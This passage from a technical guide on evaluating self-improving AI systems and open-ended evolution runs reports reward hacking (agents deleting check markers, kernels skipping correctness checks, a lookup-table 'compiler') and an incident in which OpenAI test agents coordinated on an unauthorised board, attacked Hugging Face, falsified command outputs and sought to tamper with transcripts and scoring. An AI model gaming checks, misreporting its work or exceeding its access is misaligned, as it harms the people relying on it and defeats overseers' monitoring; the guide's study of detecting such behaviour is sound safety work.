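With a million candidates, the best score averages 6.9 and its expected true value is 3.4. The larger search has found a better candidate, but the gap between score and true value has grown from 2.3 to 3.4. With an error-free metric, a search of only a thousand candidates would have found one almost as good, with an average true value of 3.2.

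This result depends on the errors being normal, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose instead that they are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. One error in 100 is then above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. The true values still follow a normal distribution and hardly ever exceed 5, so the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error:

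| Candidates | Errors | Best score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Normal | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Normal | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | Heavy-tailed | About 38 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | Heavy-tailed | About 1,200 | 0.003 |

In the heavy-tailed case, searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the score about thirtyfold, but the winner is no better than a candidate picked at random. The heavy-tailed scores are medians because a few enormous values dominate the mean.

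An exploit acts like one of these huge errors. It is rare, but it can raise a score far more than a real improvement would. In an evolving system, an exploit is also worse than a lucky trial. The lucky program and its descendants will probably score lower next time, but a program that exploits a flaw in the scorer passes the exploit on to its offspring.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared the scores that coding agents could see with the agents' results on more realistic tasks. The share of optimisations that improved only the visible score rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

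### Cases of metric exploitation

Researchers knew about such exploits long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes of unexpected results, drawn from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. Two of its four categories cover exploits, either of fitness functions that didn't capture what the researcher wanted or of bugs. The other two cover solutions that exceeded expectations and similarities to living things.

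We can't use the collection to estimate how often exploitation happens, because the editors chose the stories as a "greatest hits". But it explains why published results may understate how common exploitation is. Researchers usually treated an exploit as an obstacle, fixed the bug and never wrote about it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent example, coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps the versions that still work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried using it to fix a fault in which an agent claims to have used a tool when it hasn't. An automatic check scored each agent's output from 0 to 2. After 150 iterations, one agent had a perfect 2.0, which it had reached after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the check relied on, so the check could no longer detect the fault. The best agent that did not game the check scored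 1.67. Keeping only the top scorer would have discarded this agent, which had made real progress.

In the same year, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. The company claimed some were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and that some results were bogus. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluation, and promised to revise its paper and results.

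*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) also gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. If a real improvement makes a kernel twice as fast, the distribution of these errors is clearly heavy-tailed.

The best-documented case from 2026 comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a set of tests that each checked one feature. The researchers kept back a second set that combined the same features, as real users would. They define the gap as

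Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A single search produced both of these candidates:

| Candidate | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The second candidate stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and compiled nothing. It came later in the search and was chosen over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on those tests.

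Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. On a database task, for example, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The largest gaps between visible and held-out pass rates tended to occur on the largest tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only a fifth of the variation.

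Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, their term for gaming a metric. That seems too broad. Suppose ordinary bugs leave each feature of a program working 90% of the time, independently of the others. The program will pass 90% of the tests that use one feature but only 0.9³, or 73%, of those that need three, a gap of 17 points without any gaming. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but finding the cause requires reading the code.

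### Fresh re-evaluation

The easiest remedy is to test the winner again. If the error in the earlier example comes entirely from random variation between trials, the winner among 1,000 candidates will average 4.6 on the first test but 2.3, its true value, on a fresh one. Retesting can also correct the inflated scores in MAP-Elites archives.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used scores on 50 programming tasks to guide its search for better agents, and the score rose from 14.0% for the first agent to 38.0% for the best one. Zhang and colleagues then tested both on the full benchmark, where the first agent scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%. The first agent's score hardly changed, so the 50 tasks were probably not unusually easy. The best agent's score fell by more than 7 points, but the standard error of a 38% score on 50 tasks is also about 7 points, so luck on those tasks could easily account for the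 drop. Most of the improvement was real, since the score still more than doubled on the full benchmark.

Re-evaluation can't remove an error that repeats. The agent that deleted the markers, for example, would score 2.0 every time. If half of the error variance in our example came from a lasting flaw in the scorer, the winner would average 3.4 on a fresh test, still 1.1 above its true value.

A safeguard against luck can also have no effect. The final agent from AIDE² included a rule that penalised suspiciously high scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on their records and found that it had never changed which candidate the agent chose, because it left all the candidates in the same order.

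### Held-out metrics

A held-out metric is one that the evaluator uses only for checking and the system never selects on. It can reveal lasting flaws in the metric used for selection, provided it doesn't share them. For example, if a run selects programs for novelty in length and self-copying, the evaluator might hold out novelty in how they respond to parasites. If novelty rises in length and self-copying but not in responses to parasites, the run may only be producing variations that suit the selection metric.

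SpecBench provides the clearest evidence that held-out metrics can detect gaming. The lookup table scored far above the genuine compiler on the visible tests but below it on the held-out tests. Held-out metrics can also support a positive result. When Zhang and colleagues selected the best agent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and tested it on another, Polyglot, it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. When they selected on Polyglot and tested on SWE-bench, the gain was much smaller, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

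Zhao and colleagues report, however, that *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, found that language-model judges detected it better than held-out tests did. This is probably because a judge can read the code, whereas a test only produces a pass or a fail. Judges also miss some hacks, so it makes sense to use both.

A small gap doesn't prove that an artifact is sound either. Zhao and colleagues point out that their held-out tests can't cover every use of a program.

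Held-out metrics also become less reliable when evaluators use them to choose between systems. Suppose ten finalists all have a true value of 2.3, and the held-out metric has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator picks the finalist with the best held-out score, that score will average 3.8, even though the true value is 2.3. The evaluator then needs another metric to check the result. It therefore helps to keep at least one metric for the end and to record every time anyone looks at it.

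### Changing or combining measures

Evaluators can also change the metric when the system starts to exploit it. An exploit that works on one metric may not work on the next, in which case lineages that depend on it lose their advantage. Weidinger and colleagues recommend refining measures over time, as the car industry did when it extended its idea of safety from drivers' mistakes to car design, and later to pedestrians and cyclists.

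This can be the hardest part of a project. AlphaEvolve evolves programs to maximise a score its user defines. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used it, reports that the most time-consuming task was revising the scoring and related choices until they matched the intended goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months on similar work with AlphaEvolve.

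The evidence that a better measure reduces gaming is mixed. Zhao and colleagues repeated some tasks with extra visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely moved on several others. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent has the ability but needs more feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard. Each run used the same tests throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the metric changes during a run.

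Combining measures has a clearer statistical benefit. If two measures have independent errors of the size in our example, selecting the best of 1,000 by their average raises its expected true value from 2.3 to 2.6 and cuts its expected error from 2.3 to 1.3. These figures assume normal errors. If the errors have heavy tails, one huge error can still dominate the average, so it is safer to require a good score on each measure separately.

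As when replacing a judge model, the evaluator should rescore the saved artifacts with both the old metric and the new one.

### Separating the scorer from the system

A system that can read or alter its scorer has more ways to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues hid the code of their hallucination check from the agents during self-modification. The agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible, though the researchers don't report how much more often. Hiding the code didn't stop all gaming, since the agent with the perfect score gamed the check anyway.

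AIDE² goes further by separating two scores. Each research agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the outer system selects agents on private results that they never see. Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on a separate family of kernel-writing tasks. They counted cases where a kernel's speed-up in an isolated test did not carry over when they used it to train a neural network:

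| Agent | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Final agent | 32% |
| Agent developed by people | 39% |

This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the separation caused the decline. Out of 38 cases per agent, the number fell from 21 to 12, and the final agent led the one developed by people by only three cases. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which rewrites made the difference. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer solutions that would generalise to hidden data. A fairer test would repeat the run with selection on the public scores. The researchers work for Weco AI, the company that developed the system, so an independent replication would be valuable.

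Separation prevents some exploits but not others. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for kernels, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, using checks during the run and a language model that inspected the code. In 134 cases, the kernel had tampered with functions such as the timer, which would have been impossible if those functions had been out of its reach. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. Moving the timer elsewhere wouldn't prevent that, because the scorer would still accept the less precise results. These figures include only the exploits that the checks caught.

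Even a system designed with separate scores may not be fully separated. A bug in one of AIDE²'s scoring scripts made every test case fail if one did, and the final agent included a patch that fixed it. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a good sign because the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, but it also means the agent's code could affect its own grading. An evaluator can guard against this by running the scorer on a separate machine that receives only the finished artifact, and by checking after the run that the scorer's code has not changed.

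## Sample a run that is too large to read

Even with well-tested metrics, someone has to read some of the artifacts. Reading ten million artifacts at one minute each would take a person 19 years without a break, while reading 3,000 would take 50 hours. How the evaluator chooses those 3,000 determines what they can learn about the rest.

### When a sample contains nothing harmful

If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen artifacts and none is harmful, the run may still contain harmful ones that the sample missed. When a share p of the run is harmful, the chance of missing every case is

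(1 − p)^3000

Suppose none of 3,000 artifacts sampled at random from a run has some property. If 0.1% of the run's artifacts had it, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5%. A larger share would probably have shown up, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If none of n random artifacts has the property, it puts the upper bound at 3/n.

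In a run of ten million artifacts, 0.1% is 10,000 cases. The evaluator can't tell from this sample whether the true number is close to 10,000 or zero. To lower the bound to 100 cases, the evaluator would have to read 300,000 artifacts without finding a harmful one.

The rule holds only if the reader recognises every harmful artifact. If a judge model detects only 60% of them, the bound rises to 3/1,800, or 0.17%, the same as if a perfect reader had read 1,800 artifacts.

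It also assumes that the evaluator drew each artifact independently. Suppose they picked 30 lineages at random and read 100 artifacts from each. If a lineage's artifacts are either all harmful or all harmless, the sample contains only 30 independent observations, and up to about 10% of lineages could be harmful.

### How many kinds the sample missed

An evaluator may also want to know how much of the run's variety a sample missed. Suppose they read 2,000 random artifacts and sort them into 300 kinds, of which 120 appear once and 40 appear twice.

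The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next artifact belongs to a kind not yet seen:

f₁ / n = 120 / 2,000 = 6%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of artifacts read. This works because, if you shuffled the 2,000 artifacts and read them again, the last one would be of a new kind only if nothing else in the sample matched it, which is true of 120 of them. The standard error in this case is about 0.7 percentage points.

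The estimate also implies that about 6% of the run, or 600,000 artifacts, belongs to kinds that the sample missed. It doesn't say how many kinds that is. For this, ecologists use Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao proposed:

kinds seen + f₁² / (2f₂) = 300 + 120² / (2 × 40) = 480

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If many kinds appear once and few appear twice, the sample has probably missed a lot of others.

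Chao1 is a lower bound, and the true number of kinds can be much higher. Suppose the run also contains 10,000 kinds with a single artifact each. A sample of 2,000 artifacts would include about two of them, raising the estimate from 480 to 488. Rare kinds like these hardly affect an effective number of kinds such as inverse Simpson, but they could include the most important artifacts in the run.

Both estimates are also sensitive to sorting mistakes. If a language model wrongly gives 1% of the artifacts a new label each, it adds 20 kinds that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate then rises from 6% to 7%, and Chao1 from 480 to 565. An evaluator should therefore reread each artifact that seems to be the only one of its kind before using either formula.

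### When the source keeps changing

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume a fixed source, in which each kind's chance of appearing stays constant. A finished record meets this condition if the evaluator samples at random from the whole record. But the Good–Turing estimate then applies to the next artifact drawn from the record, which may be very different from the next one the system will produce.

For example, a system might produce 50 equally common kinds of artifact in its first week and 50 new ones in its second. A sample of 2,000 artifacts from the first week would contain each kind about 40 times, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind would be zero, but every artifact in the second week would be of a new kind.

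Evaluators can partly solve this by sampling at regular checkpoints and testing each prediction on the next sample. Here 2,000 artifacts come from each checkpoint (the data are invented):

| Checkpoint | Kinds seen once | Predicted share of unseen kinds in next sample | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 110 | 5.5% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 180 | 9.0% | 9.5% |

The first and third predictions are about right, so there is no sign that the system changed during those intervals. The second is far too low, which suggests that the system began producing new kinds, or many more of its rare ones, between checkpoints 2 and 3. Outputs from that interval are worth reading more closely.

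Repeated sampling detects a change only after it has happened. It can also miss kinds that appear and die out between checkpoints, and there is no later sample to test the last one.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it may contain very few artifacts from a group that matters. Stratified sampling divides the run into groups (strata), such as lineages, checkpoints or types of agent, and samples each one separately. A targeted search looks for artifacts with extreme scores, unusual behaviour descriptors or particular words.

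| Method | Best use | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating how common something is | None in the estimated shares, but rare cases are usually missing |
| Stratified | Studying small groups | Exaggerates small groups unless the evaluator reweights them |
| Targeted | Finding extreme cases | Finds only what the search criterion can detect |

Suppose 100,000 of the ten million artifacts belong to a newly evolved lineage. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. If none of these were harmful, up to 10% of the lineage could still be. An evaluator who instead reads 1,500 artifacts from the new lineage and 1,500 from the rest could lower that bound to 0.2%.

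The evaluator then has to correct for the unequal sampling. If 15 of the 1,500 artifacts sampled from the new lineage are harmful and none of the others are, the harmful share of the sample is 15/3,000, or 0.5%. But the new lineage makes up only 1% of the run, and 1% of its sampled artifacts are harmful, so the estimate for the whole run is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 50 times too high.

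A targeted search can find cases that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but it can't show how common they are. If half of the 100 strangest artifacts are harmful, harmful artifacts could still be a tiny share of the whole run. The search also misses harmful artifacts that look ordinary. The evaluator can check for these by reading a random sample of what the search did not select, though the rule of three applies to that sample too.

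### Sorting a record with language models

Language models can read far more of a record than people can. An early example is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
2. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, and an algorithm called k-means groups similar ones into a chosen number of clusters.
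3. A language model reads some summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. A language model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics to specific ones.
5. Analysts browse the clusters on a map or a tree.

The team estimated that this would cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations. They checked the results in several ways:

| What they checked | Number checked | Accuracy |
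|---|---|---|
| Summaries of random conversations | 100 | 93% |
| Summaries of conversations flagged as potentially harmful | 100 | 98% |
| Assignments to clusters | 5,904 | 97% |
| The whole process, on synthetic conversations | 19,476 | 94% |

Random guessing would have scored 5% on the last measure. But the synthetic conversations came from a known list of topics, and real ones may not fit a single topic so neatly. The most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. This problem may be worse for agents, whose records can be much longer.

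An accuracy of 94% is good enough to find the main topics but not to count rare ones. Suppose 100,000 conversations are divided among 20 topics, and one topic has only 100 of them. If 6% of conversations are put under the wrong topic and the errors spread evenly, the rare topic will contain 94 of its own conversations and about 315 from other topics, so it will look about four times as common as it is.

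Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also normally discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations. An evaluator studying simulated organisms has no reason to use the filter, since the small clusters may be the most interesting ones.

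K-means has a related weakness. It puts every item in some cluster, even one that resembles nothing else, so evaluators can miss a new kind of artifact because it has been grouped with the nearest old ones. They can look for such cases by reading the items furthest from the centre of each cluster.

Clio can also show which clusters are worth reading by revealing where two imperfect measures disagree. In one comparison, the measures were a language model's ratings of how concerning conversations were and the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Their averages for each cluster had a correlation of 0.71. In some clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and in others they had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

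### How investigators studied 1,200 agents

By 2026, investigators were using language models to read agents' full records as well as to group short summaries. The largest public example began in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

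OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on site over three visits, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their copy of the message board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, they counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also had transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process).

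At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked how much this search had missed by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts OpenAI had supplied. A more detailed search by OpenAI later raised this to six.

Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval is 4–48% for three matches and 16–68% for six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the selected transcripts. Allowing for missed matches, they contained roughly 30% of the activity, even though OpenAI had chosen them for their connection to the attack.

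For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They traced six more to an agent in the set but not to a specific action, and could not trace the last one.

They concluded from 99 out of 100 sampled messages that agents in the set had written well over 95% of all messages. That is reasonable, but with a sample this small, almost 5% could still be missing. Sampling messages also favours talkative agents, since one that posted 500 times is 500 times as likely to appear as one that posted once. The test is therefore better at measuring how much of the conversation the transcripts cover than how many quiet agents are missing.

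The larger set helped the investigators correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but once they could trace messages to their authors, they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

### Classifying the messages and transcripts

The investigators sorted the messages with text patterns, such as whether an entry began with a word like "ask" or "result". Sharing information was the largest category, with about 37,000 messages, followed by questions and requests, with about 19,000. Some patterns worked badly. One that was meant to find automatic alerts that agents had set up to learn about the scoring program matched 351 entries, but the investigators expect most of these to be false positives.

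OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts in 12 "sweeps", each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The model read every transcript in sections, listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Another copy then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, stratified to include some from each subcategory.

The sweeps returned false positives and missed real cases. One sweep for agents that had considered warning people about the attack found ten, but only three to six were genuine. Another found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the recorded output of their own commands. The investigators know it missed several others.

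They don't report an overall miss rate. An evaluator can estimate one by adding transcripts with known problems and counting how many the model finds, as in the known-answer tests for metrics. If the model finds 40 of 50 added transcripts, it probably misses about a fifth of similar ones, though real cases may be harder to spot.

The early sweeps also covered too few transcripts to find uncommon behaviour. In the first visit, the investigators often searched only 10 to 30. If 7% of transcripts contain some behaviour, a random sample of 10 has a 48% chance of missing it, and a sample of 30 has an 11% chance.

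The estimates also depended on how tampering was defined. The final sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring. When the model could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer directly, the investigators merged the two categories in their graphs.

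The investigators tested their method for estimating when each action happened more thoroughly. The transcripts didn't record these times, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the date or received a dated reply. They hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and predicted each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, the largest was about nine hours, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur close together, which makes them easier to predict than the times of most other actions.

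### What the METR investigation could establish

The scale of the communication is well supported because the investigators could count the messages directly. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it relies on a language model's classifications. Good evidence also suggests that the agents were organised. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. The 95% interval for this share is 15% to 49%, so the coordinator's influence was probably wide, but its exact extent is unclear.

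The agents' motives are harder to establish. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour, and classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Agents that joined earlier, before hundreds of others were taking part, may also have had different motives.

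Another problem is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to verify. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they described, so they may have been too charitable.

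Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. One of them half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They still say that investigating the incident by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time available, which seems right given how much they had to read.

The investigators also can't rule out a few cases of more serious deception. The falsified outputs they saw were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Agents also communicated in a few places that the copy of the message board didn't cover. The findings apply almost entirely to 7–13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

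The agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. The investigators also couldn't test explanations by rerunning the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

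## Find causes by rerunning and altering the system

Rerunning a system can settle questions that its record leaves open, because a record usually fits several explanations. Suppose that two kinds of program, P and Q, always become common and rare together in a system like Tierra. Q may depend on P, P may depend on Q, or both may depend on something else. What would happen to Q if someone removed P depends on which explanation is right. An evaluator who understands the system can predict the result before removing P.

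### Models that fit the past and disagree about the future

Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, show how little a good fit can tell us about interventions. They used data from 110 laboratory microcosms, each with three to five species of single-celled aquatic organism that researchers had counted daily for 19 days. To each microcosm they fitted a standard model:

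(1/n_i) × dn_i/dt = r_i + Σ a_ij n_j

Here n_i is the abundance of species i, r_i is its own growth rate, and a_ij is the effect of each member of species j on that rate. For every microcosm, the team found 500 sets of parameters that fitted the counts about equally well. They simulated suppressing one species to predict whether each of the others would become more or less common. They called a prediction ambiguous if fewer than 85% of the 500 models gave the same direction, and 91% of the predictions were ambiguous. Fewer than 1% of the interactions had a consistent type (competition, mutual benefit or predation) across the models.

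The models weren't good at forecasting either. The team refitted them to the first 18 days and took the best 50 for each microcosm. None predicted the abundance of every species on the last day to within 25%. Assuming that nothing would change from one day to the next worked about as well as using the models.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The team showed that the models contradict one another, but they never suppressed a species in a real microcosm, so they couldn't show how often each model is wrong. They also tested only one family of equations. Still, an evaluator who had picked a single well-fitting model would not have known that hundreds of others contradicted it.

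### Save, fork, alter, compare

With software, an evaluator can settle such disagreements by trying the intervention on a copy:

1. Write down the explanation and what it predicts.
2. Save the complete state of the run, including the environment and the archive.
3. Make several forks with new random seeds and change nothing else. These show how much the outcome varies by chance.
4. Make the same number of forks with one part altered or removed.
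5. Run all the forks for the same length of time and compare the outcomes.

Removing something usually has side effects, which need a control of their own. Suppose an evaluator thinks that parasites drive the evolution of new defences in a system like Tierra. Deleting the parasites also frees memory, so the evaluator makes a further set of forks and deletes the same number of programs at random. The results might be as follows (the data are invented):

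| Change at the fork | Forks in which a new defence evolved |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| Random programs deleted | 13 of 20 |
| Parasites deleted | 4 of 20 |

If parasites made no difference, a gap as large as 13 to 4 would arise only about 1% of the time. Freed memory can't explain the gap, because deleting random programs also freed memory. A defence still evolved in four altered forks, perhaps because parasites had evolved again. The evaluator can check this. Comparing one altered fork with one unaltered fork would have shown very little, because six unaltered forks also produced no new defence.

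Ecoffet and colleagues give two examples of interventions in real ecosystems that went wrong without such a rehearsal. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve.

### How much of the outcome was already settled

Forks are useful even without alterations, as in the divergence experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed. Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami's 2004 study of chance and history in digital evolution is a precedent, but Ecoffet and colleagues note that it did not cover safety or recent open-ended algorithms. They recommend starting with low-stakes systems.

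By forking several saved states, an evaluator can estimate how much of the outcome depends on history. Suppose they save five separate runs after the same amount of computation, make ten forks of each, and measure diversity at the end. Forks of the same state have a variance of 5 units. The averages for the five states have a variance of 15.5, but an average of ten forks still contains a tenth of the chance variation, or 0.5, which leaves 15 units between states. Then

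share explained by history before the fork = 15 / (15 + 5) = 75%

The other 25% comes from chance after the fork.

This estimate is rough because it uses only five histories. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the 95% interval is about 47% to 96%. Forking each of 25 states twice would also take 50 forks and would narrow the interval to about 52% to 88%, but would require 25 original runs.

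The two parts of the variance correspond to two meanings of "contingency" in biologists' work, identified in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018). The 5 units measure the first, that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes. The 15 units measure the second, that an outcome depends on the history leading up to it.

The share also depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that laboratory populations with the same starting point often reach similar overall fitness but differ more in other traits, and still more in their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes a similar contrast in viruses. An evaluator therefore can't apply a figure of 75% for diversity to, say, the chance that a run produces a harmful agent.

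### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They grow on glucose, in a liquid that also contains citrate, which the species can't normally use when oxygen is present. The populations have mostly evolved alike. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that fitness rose by about 70% in a typical population over 50,000 generations, and that it differs by only a few percent between typical pairs of populations. But after about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate.

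The ability to use citrate might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that works only in bacteria that already carry certain others. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by rerunning evolution from frozen samples of the populations, which serve as saved states. If the mutation was just rare, citrate use should be equally unlikely to evolve again from any sample. If it depended on earlier mutations, citrate use should evolve again more readily from later samples. The replays supported the second explanation.

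Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that besides acquiring those mutations, the bacteria had to keep their potential for this adaptation until competition subsided. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much history mattered. Their group obtained citrate use within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for it directly. These findings can all be correct, since history may matter far more under some conditions than under others. Anyone who claims that history explains an outcome should therefore state the conditions in which the forks ran.

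An evaluator can use the same design to find out when an ability became likely. If the ability evolves in none of 20 forks started from week three of a run but in 12 of 20 started from week four, something that happened in between raised its chances. The ability may still have been possible in week three, because 20 forks without a success are compatible with a probability of up to 14%.

### Tracing a complex function in Avida

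Researchers can record every ancestor of a digital organism and edit any of its instructions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how programs in Avida evolved EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match. Avida's only built-in logic operation is NAND, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations. Programs earned extra processing time for performing EQU and eight simpler logic functions. They descended from an ancestor that could copy itself but performed none of the nine functions, and 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

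In one population, the team traced the most common final program back to the ancestor through 344 steps in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. Step 110, the most surprising, destroyed the program's ability to perform the simple NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome, yet one of them was the parent of the first program to perform EQU.

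The ancestry record fits two explanations: the lineage survived such a harmful mutation by luck, or EQU depended on it. When the team reversed only this mutation in the first program with EQU, the function disappeared, so EQU did depend on it in that program. The step before EQU was harmful in 5 of the 23 populations, and EQU depended on that step in 3 of those 5.

The team also replaced each of the program's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of those were in place before any program performed EQU. So the ability appeared in a single step, but most of the instructions it needed had accumulated earlier, often because they were useful for simpler functions.

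Lenski and colleagues then tested whether the simpler functions mattered by changing which ones earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tried an average of 21.5 million genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the first row, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. Evolving EQU required some useful stepping stones, but no particular one.

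### Keeping track of ancestors in very large runs

Each of these Avida populations had 3,600 programs. In a much larger run, family links still take little space to store, but complete organisms can take a lot. Suppose a run has 100 million births. Recording an 8-byte identifier for each organism and another for its parent takes 1.6 gigabytes. If every organism also has a neural network with 22,500 two-byte weights, saving all the networks takes 4.5 terabytes. The evaluator can save space by deleting the records of organisms that died without living descendants. This preserves the exact ancestry of everything still alive but discards extinct lineages, which may include the ones needed to explain a collapse.

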